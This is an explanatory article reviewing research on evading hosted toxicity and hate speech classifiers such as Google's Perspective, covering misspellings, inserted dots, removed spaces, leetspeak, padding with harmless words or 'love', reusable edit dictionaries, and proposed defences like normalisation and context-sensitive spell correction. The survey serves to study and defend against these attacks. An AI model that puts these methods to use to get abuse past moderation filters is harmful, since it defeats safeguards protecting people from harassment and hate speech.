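# Evading commercial toxicity and content-moderation classifiers

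## How hosted moderation classifiers work and what counts as evading one

Content moderation is deciding which comments, images and videos a website shows to its users. People cannot do all of it by hand on a large site. Manual review is slow, costly and hard to apply consistently, and it exposes reviewers to harmful material (Alecci, Marchiori et al., *Old Tricks, New Models*, 2026). Sites therefore pass most submissions through a moderation classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns text or an image a score or label for harmful content such as threats, hate speech or pornography. Many sites rent access to a moderation API, a classifier that runs on the servers of a provider such as Google, OpenAI or Amazon. They send it each item and get back a score or label.

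Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly found that slightly changing a harmful comment or picture can switch these classifiers' label from unsafe to safe, even though people still recognise the harm. Researchers call this an evasion attack. Known cases include misspelled comments, attacks on the image filter in Stable Diffusion and, more recently, attacks on large language models used as moderators.

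### A comment on its way to publication

Suppose a reader posts an insult under a newspaper article. The newspaper uses Coral, comment software for newsrooms, with the toxicity filter switched on. According to Coral's *Admin Settings*, the software sends the comment to Perspective, a free moderation API from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely people are to see the comment as toxic. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Perspective can also return separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text. Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

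The score has no effect until somebody picks a threshold, the value above which the site treats a comment as unsafe. An older version of the software had a default of 0.8, according to Coral's *Toxic Comments*. If the insult scores 0.91, Coral warns the commenter that it may be toxic and offers a chance to rewrite it. Coral publishes the new version if it scores 0.6, but if it scores 0.85, Coral holds it in a queue for a human moderator to approve or reject.

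Coral can also reject any comment that contains a word on a banned list, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments that people had accepted or rejected, so the model can give a high score to an unlisted insult and, at least in principle, a low score to a harmless sentence with a rude word in it.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, its moderation API returns a yes-or-no field named "flagged", a yes or no for each category of harm, and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. OpenAI recommends using the "flagged" field for a first pass and the scores to decide what human reviewers should look at, and it advises against blocking content automatically based on a score. It also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the API, so customers may have to change their score thresholds over time. In Perspective's early documentation, Conversation AI, the research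 effort behind the service, recommended against automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

However, human review protects a site less than this advice might suggest. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement as tiered, with the classifier sorting everything and people reviewing the ambiguous or contested cases. A harmful comment that scores 0.1 doesn't look ambiguous, so it goes straight to readers, and a moderator may see it only if one of them reports it.

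### What an attacker can see

An attacker using a hosted API sees little beyond the model's outputs. The weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, stay on the provider's servers. OpenAI has named GPT-4o as the basis of its current moderation model, but Amazon and Google disclose too little about theirs for Alecci and colleagues to characterise them. The outputs also differ in detail. OpenAI returns numerical scores, Google's image service SafeSearch grades each category from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and Amazon's Rekognition returns a list of labels with confidence scores. OpenAI's API does not return the cut-off it uses to mark content as "flagged"; in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asked OpenAI to publish it.

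Ordinary commenters see even less. Disqus, a comment service, shows its "toxic" label only to a site's moderators. Coral also hides the score from commenters, but its warning reveals whether a comment crossed the threshold. Hiding this information offers less protection if the provider lets anyone open an account, because an attacker can then get it directly from the same API.

Other classifiers, such as Detoxify, can be downloaded. The company Unitary trained Detoxify on data from Jigsaw's public toxic-comment competitions, and the forum software Discourse integrated it with a separate threshold for each category. A site can run such a model itself, without sending users' comments to an outside provider. But an attacker can download the same weights, inspect them and test against them in private for as long as they like, and the only thing they don't know is which thresholds the site chose.

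An attacker is in a different position when the filter is built into an image generator, because the attacker may also be the person running the software. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in 2022, came with a filter that checks each finished picture before showing it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, could read the filter's code in a public repository, but the list of forbidden concepts was harder to read because the developers had stored it only as long strings of numbers.

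Security researchers classify these situations by what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit queries and read the predictions. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. Many researchers use "white-box" more loosely for anyone who has the model's weights, such as a Detoxify user. Under NIST's definitions, someone who has the weights but not the training data is a gray-box attacker.

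### From words and pictures to numbers

Before a text classifier processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and gives each token a number. This step is called tokenisation. A common word such as "summer" will often be a single token. If two of its letters are swapped, the software may produce several fragments that rarely appeared in that order in the model's training data, though a person can still read the word easily. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes misspelling attacks as changing a word into one that the model does not recognise but that a human reader corrects without effort.

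From the tokens the model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For a and (−4, 3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0.

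CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, places images and texts in one shared embedding space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains that OpenAI trained it to predict which picture and snippet of text belonged together. A photograph of a cat and the phrase "a photo of a cat" therefore get very similar embeddings, to use an example from *Generative Models* (2026). This makes CLIP a classifier for almost anything that someone can put into words. A program computes embeddings for the picture and several candidate descriptions, then picks the description whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's.

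Stable Diffusion's filter is a variation on that procedure. It computes the CLIP embedding of the finished image and compares it with 17 stored embeddings, one for each forbidden concept. If any similarity exceeds its concept's threshold, the filter blacks out the image.

### The two conditions of evasion

The classifier will make mistakes wherever a site sets its threshold. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it passes. If a real threat scores 0.75 and a football fan's joke about slaughtering the other team scores 0.78, no threshold handles both correctly. At 0.8 the site publishes both, and the threat is a false negative. At 0.7 it withholds both, and the joke is a false positive. On a busy platform, even a small share of false positives means many wrongly withheld comments.

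An evasion attack is a false negative that somebody has produced on purpose. It must change the classifier's verdict from unsafe to safe while leaving the harm recognisable to people. Without the second condition, deleting an insult or blurring a photograph beyond recognition would count as evasion, even though no harmful content would remain.

An attacker evading a moderation classifier can ignore some constraints that other attacks on text must satisfy. Morris and colleagues list four constraints that an altered text may have to meet: it keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, stays close to the original letter by letter, and arouses no suspicion. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but a person posting abuse mostly needs the meaning to survive, and it hardly matters if the target notices the odd spelling. Yang and colleagues likewise note that the attacker has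 to get past the automated moderator but doesn't need to deceive the human recipient.

The standard measure is the attack success rate. Alecci and colleagues define it, for a change applied to a set of images, in a way that works equally well for text:

attack success rate = (items judged unsafe before the change and safe after it) ÷ (items judged unsafe before the change)

Take ten invented comments, all of them harmful, and one kind of alteration applied to each.

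| Comments | Verdict before | Verdict after | Do people still recognise the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | unsafe | safe | yes |
| 4, 5, 6 | unsafe | safe | no |
| 7, 8 | unsafe | unsafe | yes |
| 9, 10 | safe | safe | yes |

Eight of the ten comments pass after the alteration, but the classifier had already passed comments 9 and 10 before they were altered. The formula excludes those two, so the rate is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, rather than 80%. Comments 4, 5 and 6 passed only because the alteration ruined them, so they fail the second condition. Without them, the share of successful evasions falls to 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%.

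Drops of this size happen in real experiments. Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. One attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then changed its label for the review from positive to negative, which seems reasonable given the new wording. Human judges rated how well the alterations preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened the checks on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, the success rate of one attack fell from over 80% to under 20%.

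Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found much the same with classifiers for abusive tweets. They ran a word-replacement attack on 1,000 tweets from a dataset of offensive language, then had five people score 100 pairs of original and altered tweets for similarity in meaning. The attack changed the classification of 75.4% of tweets, but they estimated the rate at 20.4% when counting only alterations that kept the meaning. On a hate speech dataset, the same restriction lowered the rate from 69.1% to 27.0%.

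The attack in these tests already had an automatic check on meaning, but it failed because it relied on the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. This encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 for "so good" and "so tasty". Opposites appear in the same contexts, so an encoder that has learned largely from context gives them similar embeddings.

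I would not read 20.4% as the true rate of evasion, however.

Two insults can differ in meaning but offend equally, so requiring similar meaning is stricter than requiring recognisable harm. Herel and colleagues also counted verdicts that flipped from harmless to offensive, as well as the reverse. The size of the drop is the more reliable finding, but it applies mainly to attacks that replace whole words, because a misspelled word keeps its meaning as long as readers can correct it.

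Images raise the same problem, because an attacker can add blur or noise until the picture is unrecognisable. For alterations of adjustable strength, Alecci and colleagues set a minimum structural similarity, a computed measure of how much of the original picture remains. This is a sensible precaution, but it still relies on a formula instead of a human viewer's judgement.

### Ordinary error and disagreement over policy

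When a classifier passes an unaltered threat, it has made an ordinary error rather than been attacked. Such errors are common. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's area under the precision-recall curve for each category on a test set of public text. This measure reaches 1 when some threshold would catch every harmful text without flagging any harmless ones. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The measure tends to be lower for rarer categories, which may account for part of the gap, but 0.637 still leaves plenty of room for ordinary errors.

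In other cases the classifier works as its provider intended, but the result doesn't suit the site. OpenAI's guide includes a still from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. A film review site would presumably want to show it. Conversely, OpenAI checks for hate and harassment only in text, so an image submitted alone scores 0 in those categories whatever it depicts. A hateful picture that passes for this reason is outside the service's coverage. Alecci and colleagues left such categories out of their tests to avoid confusing missing coverage with robustness.

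People also disagree about what is harmful. Participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated, including whether they were comfortable seeing a comment on any platform. A researcher who treats one group's labels as the truth may therefore record an "evasion" when the provider's policy allowed the comment.

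The formula for the attack success rate avoids most of this confusion because it starts from the classifier's own decision on the unaltered item. However, it ignores harmful items that the classifier missed before the alteration. If a classifier flags two of ten harmful comments, and still flags both after they are altered, the attack success rate is 0% even though eight of the ten get through.

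## Misspelling attacks on Google's Perspective API in 2017

On 23 February 2017, Jigsaw opened a public demonstration website for Perspective, where visitors could type in any phrase and see its toxicity score. Four days later, according to the University of Washington, a group of its electrical engineers posted *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). The paper showed that a doubled letter or a stray dot inside an insult could lower a whole comment's score to that of a harmless one. The New York Times was then planning to run all its comments through Perspective first, so that the model could flag abusive ones for moderators.

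### Nine phrases from the demonstration site

The researchers had black-box access and saw only a score for each phrase, which the site showed as a percentage. An ordinary commenter might have had the same access, because the API returned scores fast enough for a newspaper to show them to people as they typed.

The site displayed sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the 2016 US election. Hosseini and colleagues took nine of them, which scored from 79% to 91%, and altered the most offensive words by adding a dot between two letters, adding spaces between all the letters, or misspelling the word by repeating one letter or swapping two. They varied the words and edits to make a better demonstration, and did not search for the edit that gave the lowest score. In a separate test, they negated the same nine phrases, mostly by adding "not". Five of the nine appear below.

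| Phrase on the site | Original score | Edit to the offensive word | Score after the edit | Score when negated instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… If you think differently you're an idiot" | 84% | one letter doubled | 20% | 73% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | 86% | dot inserted | 2% | 74% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | two letters swapped | 17% | 83% |
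| "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" | 90% | dot inserted | 12% | 81% |
| "Screw you trump supporters" | 79% | spaces between letters | 17% | 68% |

The edits lowered the average score of the nine phrases from 85% to 14%, while negating the phrases lowered it only to 76%. A site with a threshold of 70% would have withheld all nine original comments and published all nine edited ones. It would also have withheld seven of the nine negated comments, including the one saying that people who voted for Hillary Clinton are not idiots.

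The negated phrases are false positives, so they don't in themselves help anyone post abuse. Some could still be insults, such as "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class", depending on how much of the phrase the "not" applies to. The 81% score for "they are not idiots" is harder to justify.

### How much depended on single words

Hosseini and colleagues also entered random words and misspellings, and Perspective gave most of them the same score, 34%, which suggests that the model could not tell them apart. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) explains how this can happen. Text classifiers of the period usually had a fixed dictionary, which was tiny compared with the number of strings that people can type. Five letters alone allow 26⁵, or almost 12 million, combinations. A model of this kind gives every string outside its dictionary the same "unknown" embedding, so it cannot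 distinguish a misspelled insult from a misspelled harmless word if neither spelling is in the dictionary.

The three results are consistent with Perspective's score depending heavily on particular words that it had learned to associate with abuse. Edits that disguised such a word sharply lowered the score. Adding "not" reversed the sentence's meaning but left the word intact, and lowered the score by only 9 points on average. A random word matched nothing the model had learned, so it received a middling score.

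Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, offer more direct evidence. When they negated the comment about Clinton's voters, it scored 86%. Deleting "not idiots", which left a broken sentence, lowered the score to 25%, and replacing those words with "clever" lowered it to 24%. The word "idiots" therefore added about 60 points, even when it was negated.

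Perspective did more than check for bad words, though. Negation lowered the scores of all nine phrases by 6 to 15 points. Hosseini and colleagues also found the model "somewhat robust" when they altered toxic words at random. The dictionary explanation is probably incomplete, because if the model had treated all misspellings alike, they should all have worked about equally well.

The problem with negation persisted for years. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) tested the first negated phrase on a later version of the model, which scored it 0.80, up from 0.73 in 2017. They also took 800 comments from Jigsaw's public datasets, retrieved in 2022, and inserted "not" before the words that contributed most to each comment's score. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective rated only 0.3% of the altered comments as non-toxic.

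That figure overstates the problem because some of the comments were little more than strings of profanity, and adding "not" before a swear word does not clearly make a comment civil.

Alexiou and Mertoguno proposed cutting each comment into segments, scoring them separately and reversing the score of any toxic segment that "not" governs. If TS is the toxicity score of a segment and w is its share of the comment's words, a comment with an ordinary first segment and a negated second one gets:

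toxicity score = w₁ × TS₁ + w₂ × (1 − TS₂)

In the researchers' example, the method changes the score of "not an idiot" from 0.932 to 0.068, which lowers the whole comment's score from 0.80 to 0.107. It correctly cleared 82% of one test set and 87% of the other. The method treats "not" as a logical operator, so it assumes that denying an insult is exactly as civil as the insult is rude. Sarcastic denials would break this assumption, and the researchers did not address sarcasm.

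### Reusable edits

Hosseini and colleagues also found that if a particular misspelling of a word lowered the score of one phrase, it was likely to lower the score of another phrase containing the same word. One would expect this from a model that relies on single words, and it made the attack much easier.

If an attacker wanted to post 1,000 abusive comments and needed ten queries to find an edit that worked, searching separately for each comment would take 10,000 queries. If the comments used the same thirty insults, the attacker could search once for each insult, save the results in a dictionary and reuse them, which would take 300 queries. Further comments using only those insults would need no more queries. The researchers raised the possibility of such a dictionary but did not report how often an edit that worked in one comment also worked in another.

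The researchers picked their nine phrases by hand and did not report how many edits they tried and discarded. The results show that the weakness existed, since one clear case is enough for that, but nine successes out of nine can't serve as an attack success rate for comments in general. The researchers also did not ask readers whether the altered comments still came across as insults. That is a safe enough assumption for a doubled letter, but it would need checking for heavier edits. The BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos* added that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that Jigsaw was still developing the tool.

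### Three proposed defences

Hosseini and colleagues' first suggestion was adversarial training, in this case adding misspelled insults to the training data with the label "toxic". They doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. Their doubt is reasonable because a five-letter word has 4⁵, or 1,024, spellings if a writer can write each letter in just four ways.

They also suggested running a spell checker before the classifier, but warned that this might cause more false alarms. A checker that restores disguised insults may also change a surname or harmless slang into an insult.

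Their last proposal was to temporarily block users who failed the threshold several times, since an attacker needs repeated attempts to find an edit that works. They mentioned no drawback, but their finding that edits could be reused suggests that an attacker could have done the trial and error on Jigsaw's demonstration site, then posted a comment that passed the newspaper's filter on the first try.

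In a statement that appears in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), Perspective's manager, CJ Adams, praised the study and agreed that the model, still at a very early stage, could only detect patterns resembling the toxicity it had already seen. He added that users could submit corrections, which Jigsaw would use to improve it. Hosseini and colleagues had warned that if the model learned from users' corrections, attackers could submit false ones to train it to give certain phrases low scores, though the researchers did not test this.

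### Restoring altered words before scoring

Two later groups developed the spell-checking idea. Both left Perspective unchanged and tried to restore the text before it reached the model, a step called normalisation.

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano started from the 155 sample comments on Perspective's website and kept the 24 that scored above 60%. A program altered the toxic words in each comment by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, inserting punctuation or spaces, and repeating letters. It produced 1,000 versions of each comment with about half the characters in those words altered and another 1,000 with nearly all of them altered. The total was 48,000 altered comments, a larger test than the Washington study. The average score fell below 50% for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter setting and for 22 at the heavier one.

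The proposed filter has a list of toxic terms in plain English. It searches each comment for approximate matches, allowing for substituted symbols, separators and repeated letters, and replaces each match with the listed term. Perspective then scores the repaired comment. With the filter on, the average score came within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments at the lighter setting and for 20 at the heavier one. The largest remaining gaps were 0.15 and 0.26. All 24 comments averaged above 0.7, so a site with that threshold would typically have caught them. Processing took almost twice as long because each comment went through two web services instead of one.

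These numbers are good, but the test was easy. The researchers built the list by scoring every word in the same 24 comments and keeping those above 50%, so it already contained every word the filter would have to find. A real commenter can choose an insult that isn't on the list. The list also contained "rubbish", "a shame" and "nationalists", which appear in many civil comments, and the experiment included no harmless comments to measure the filter's false positives. Some of the heavily altered comments were probably not evasions, since the researchers thought that text becomes illegible to people at high levels of corruption.

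A second filter, used for negated comments, deleted phrases such as "not stupid", and most scores then fell below 0.5. Perspective also changed between February and September 2017. Its scores for the original comments rose and its scores for the negated ones fell, although the negated comments still scored above 0.5.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, used more varied material and did not need a list of insults. They chose 2,767 comments from a Perspective dataset, identified the most toxic word in each (the one whose removal lowered the score most), and made one or two random changes to its letters. The scores of the 2,380 comments that had started above 0.5 fell by 32%.

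That is far less than the average drop of 84% for the nine phrases from 2017. The model may have improved since then, and some comments contained other, unaltered toxic words. But random edits would also be expected to lower scores less than edits chosen because they work. Gong and colleagues give an example of a chosen edit, in which replacing one letter of "stupid" with an asterisk lowered a comment's score from 86% to 8%.

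The researchers' spelling corrector works in two stages. It first looks up each word in a vocabulary drawn from Wikipedia. If the word is missing, it collects the valid words, often several, that are the fewest edits away, counting each added, deleted, replaced or swapped letter as one edit. When the researchers misspelled "hate" as "ahte" in the phrase "anti American hate groups", both "hate" and "ate" were one edit away, and a rival spell checker changed it to "ate".

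The second stage settles such ties by context. Each candidate has an embedding, and so does each neighbouring word. The program finds the weighted sum of the neighbours' embeddings that comes closest to the candidate's, and measures the distance that remains. It does this four times, with one, two, three and four neighbours on each side, and adds up the results:

total distance = d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + d₄/4

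The method picks the candidate with the smallest total. Dividing by the size of the window gives the nearest words the most influence. In "the stupid and stubborn administrators", for instance, "stubborn" is better evidence than "administrators" that the damaged word describes an unpleasant character.

The method restored the right word in 84.0% of cases, compared with 71.3% for Ekphrasis, a tool designed for social media text, 47.6% for the general spell checker PyEnchant, and 32.3% for a checker based on Google's search engine. It also brought the toxicity scores closer to the originals than any of the other tools did. A few scores ended up higher than the originals because the method also corrected abusive words that the comments' original authors had misspelled.

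The gains were much smaller on misspellings that people had made themselves. Gong and colleagues trained their own classifier to sort tweets into racist, sexist or neither, and ran the corrector on the 571 test tweets that contained misspellings. The share of racist tweets that the classifier found rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but the share of sexist tweets fell from 77.5% to 76.7%. Averaged over the three categories, the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items found with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.727 to 0.737. Slang caused some of the errors. The corrector changed one abusive abbreviation to "keys", and the classifier then got the tweet wrong.

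## Word boundaries and added words against hate speech detectors in 2018

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) removed the spaces between words in hateful comments and added harmless words to them. They tested these changes on Perspective and on seven hate speech detectors from earlier research. They could retrain the seven detectors and inspect their training data, which made it easier to work out why an edit succeeded.

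Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. It attacks people because of their ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or another part of their identity, so "you're an idiot" is toxic but not hateful.

### Seven detectors and four collections of comments

The seven detectors came from four papers. The simplest type, logistic regression, gives each feature of a text a weight and adds up the weights. The others were neural networks: a small one called a multilayer perceptron, an LSTM that processes a text word by word, and a CNN+GRU that detects short word patterns and then processes them in order.

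| Model | Unit of text | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | characters | Wikipedia: 13,590 personal attacks, 102,274 other comments |
| Multilayer perceptron | characters | the same Wikipedia comments |
| Logistic regression | words | Offensive tweets: 1,430 hateful, 19,190 offensive, 4,163 neither |
| CNN+GRU | words | the same tweets, with "offensive" and "neither" merged |
| CNN+GRU | words | Racism and sexism: 5,013 racist or sexist tweets, 10,796 others |
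| LSTM | words | the same racism and sexism tweets |
| CNN+GRU | words | Refugees and Muslims: 414 hateful tweets, 2,021 others |

These were respectable models. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected the Wikipedia comments and found that their classifier was as good as the combined judgement of three crowd workers. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected the offensive tweets by searching for words from a hate speech lexicon, then asked crowd workers which were hateful and which were merely rude.

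### Failure on unfamiliar data

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, calculated from precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hateful comments found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 100 hateful comments and a model flags 80 comments, of which 60 are hateful. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67. Accuracy would be misleading because a model that flagged nothing would classify about 88% of the Wikipedia comments correctly. To compare datasets, Gröndahl and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the hateful and ordinary classes.

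They first retrained four of the models on every dataset. The type of model made little difference, with the best and worst scores on any one dataset at most 0.07 apart. They then took models trained on one dataset and tested them on the others. Scores on the kind of data a model was trained on are in bold.

| Model and training data | Wikipedia | Offensive tweets (merged) | Racism and sexism | Refugees and Muslims |
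|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wikipedia | **0.86** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Wikipedia | **0.86** | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| CNN+GRU, offensive tweets | 0.11 | **0.70** | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| CNN+GRU, racism and sexism | 0.14 | 0.28 | **0.83** | 0.44 |
| LSTM, racism and sexism | 0.23 | 0.33 | **0.78** | 0.47 |
| CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.81** |

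No model scored above 0.51 on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. That is very poor, since labeling every comment ordinary would score between 0.41 and 0.49 if the test sets had the same mix as the full datasets. Labeling every Wikipedia comment an attack would score about 0.10, so the three CNN+GRU models, which scored 0.11 to 0.14, must have flagged most of the ordinary Wikipedia comments.

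Vocabulary is part of the trouble. In a similar transfer test, *Improved two-stage hate speech classification for twitter based on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that only about half of the 18,367 different words in the new data had appeared in the training data. The datasets also define hateful content differently. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reports that the guidelines for the racism and sexism tweets counted the use of a slur as grounds for a hateful label, while Davidson's team told its crowd workers that no single word was enough. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the racism and sexism data, and their tweets appeared in both the training set and the test set, so a model could do well there by learning how those two people write.

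Yin and Zubiaga also criticise the cross-test because the character models all came from Wikipedia and the word models all came from Twitter, so the effect of the model cannot be separated from the effect of the data. The main finding has held up in better-controlled work, though. In a 2019 experiment that Yin and Zubiaga review, Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned one type of model, BERT, on four datasets, and F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when they switched to another dataset.

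*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) still reports limited progress towards hate speech models that work on unseen material. Newer scores are higher, however. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the best models trained on synthetic hate speech exceeded an F1 of 70% on three of four outside datasets.

### What each kind of edit disturbs

Gröndahl and colleagues tried three families of edits, each in two versions, and automated all of them.

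- **Altered words.** One program swapped two letters inside a word but left the first and last letters alone, because readers depend on those most. Another replaced letters with numbers that look like them, a style known as leetspeak.
- **Altered word boundaries.** One program split words by inserting a space, and another removed every space in the comment.
- **Added words.** A program added 10 to 50 harmless words to the end, either common English words or words from the ordinary comments in the model's training data. The second version requires some knowledge of that data.

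A word-based model treats every word outside its dictionary as the same "unknown" token. It normally receives the comment "I hate you" as three familiar words, one of which is strong evidence of hostility. Splitting "hate" in two changes the input to "I", unknown, unknown, "you". Removing all the spaces reduces the input to a single unknown token, the same input the model would receive from a harmless sentence without spaces.

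How a model classifies text with unknown tokens depends on what it learned about such tokens in training. When the researchers tested the detectors on rude but non-hateful tweets, the CNN+GRU trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims correctly classified 89% of them as non-hateful, far more than any other model. It did so because more than 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its small vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless tweets.

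Character-based models lose less information when spaces are removed. The two in this study used fragments of one to five characters. "Hate" contains ten such fragments, from single letters to the whole word, and all ten remain without the spaces around it. The models lose only fragments that include a space, such as the one that shows where "hate" begins.

A word of six different letters contains 20 fragments of one to five letters. Inserting a space in the middle preserves 12 of them, while swapping the two middle letters preserves only 8, so a character model should tolerate inserted spaces better than typos.

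Added words leave the abuse intact and work on the total instead. Suppose a logistic regression starts from −1.0 and has these invented weights:

| Words | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| starting value | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| "you" | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| "are", "an" | 0 | −0.8 |
| "idiot" | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| five harmless words, −0.6 each | −3.0 | −0.8 |

The model converts a total t into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ). The insult alone has a total of 2.2, which gives 0.90. The five extra words lower the total to −0.8, which gives 0.31. The comment then passes at a threshold of 0.5, although a person would still see the insult.

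Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to classifiers weighing all the text in a comment together, even though one hateful remark makes the comment hateful however much pleasant text surrounds it. Spammers had exploited the same weakness years earlier by padding emails with ordinary words, and a similar dilution later worked against Stable Diffusion's image filter.

### The measured damage

The researchers altered only the hateful comments in each test set and reported F1 for the hateful class alone. A score of 0.00 means the model detected none of the hateful comments.

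| Model and training data | Unaltered | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Words from training data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (characters), Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Multilayer perceptron (characters), Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression (words), offensive tweets | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
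| CNN+GRU, offensive tweets (merged) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU, racism and sexism | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, racism and sexism | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Removing spaces disabled every word-based model. Character models did much better and were unaffected by inserted spaces, but added words still hurt them badly. These F1 scores can be converted only roughly into attack success rates. If a character model began with precision and recall of 0.75 each, a fall to an F1 of 0.48 would mean that about 47% of the comments it used to catch got through.

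Added words barely affected the word-based logistic regression. That model sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither, and most of its non-hateful examples were offensive. Ordinary English words don't make a tweet look offensive, so adding them did little to shift the model's prediction from hateful to offensive, its largest class.

The comparison between characters and words has the same flaw as the cross-test, because both character models were trained and tested on Wikipedia comments. These averaged 84 words, while tweets averaged about 20. Thirty added words would make up more than half of the resulting text for a typical tweet but only about a quarter for a typical Wikipedia comment, so that attack was milder against the character models. Length can't explain the results for spaces, though, which match the prediction based on surviving fragments.

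### Adding "love"

The researchers then combined the two most effective edits by removing all the spaces from a comment and adding the word "love", which they expected to be rare in hate speech. *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, an announcement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, gives the example of "I hate you" becoming "Ihateyou love". A word-based model receives this as an unknown token followed by a friendly word.

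The word-based models' F1 scores fell to 0.01 or less, and the character models' scores fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. These are probably scores for the hateful class, although Gröndahl and colleagues label them as averages over both classes. An average of zero would mean that the models had also misjudged every ordinary comment.

Adding "love" had little effect on these results. Removing the spaces had already lowered the word-based models' scores to 0.01 or less, and the extra word lowered the character models' scores by at most another 0.02. The attack included it in case a model had learned to treat unknown tokens as hateful.

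The researchers tested Perspective on the nine sample comments from the 2017 misspelling study. The old edits were now much less effective, with the edited comments averaging 0.72, compared with 0.14 in 2017, although one still dropped to 0.38. The new attack lowered the nine comments' average score from 0.94 to 0.34 and brought every score below 0.40, the upper limit of the range Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

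Eight of the nine attacked comments scored 0.35 or 0.37, even though they ranged from "It's stupid and wrong" to a long string of insults. This suggests that Perspective was returning a near-default score, as it had for random words in 2017.

The researchers did not test the removal of spaces separately on Perspective. Kahu and Ahuja (2025) did so in *All You Need is "Leet"*, a student project that seems to date from around 2019. On 20,705 tweets, most of which Perspective rated as toxic, removing spaces lowered the average score by 46.8 points and moved 79.8% of the tweets below 0.66, their threshold for toxicity. Typos lowered the average by 18.1 points and moved 31.2%. Perspective evidently had trouble with missing word boundaries even when the word "love" was not added.

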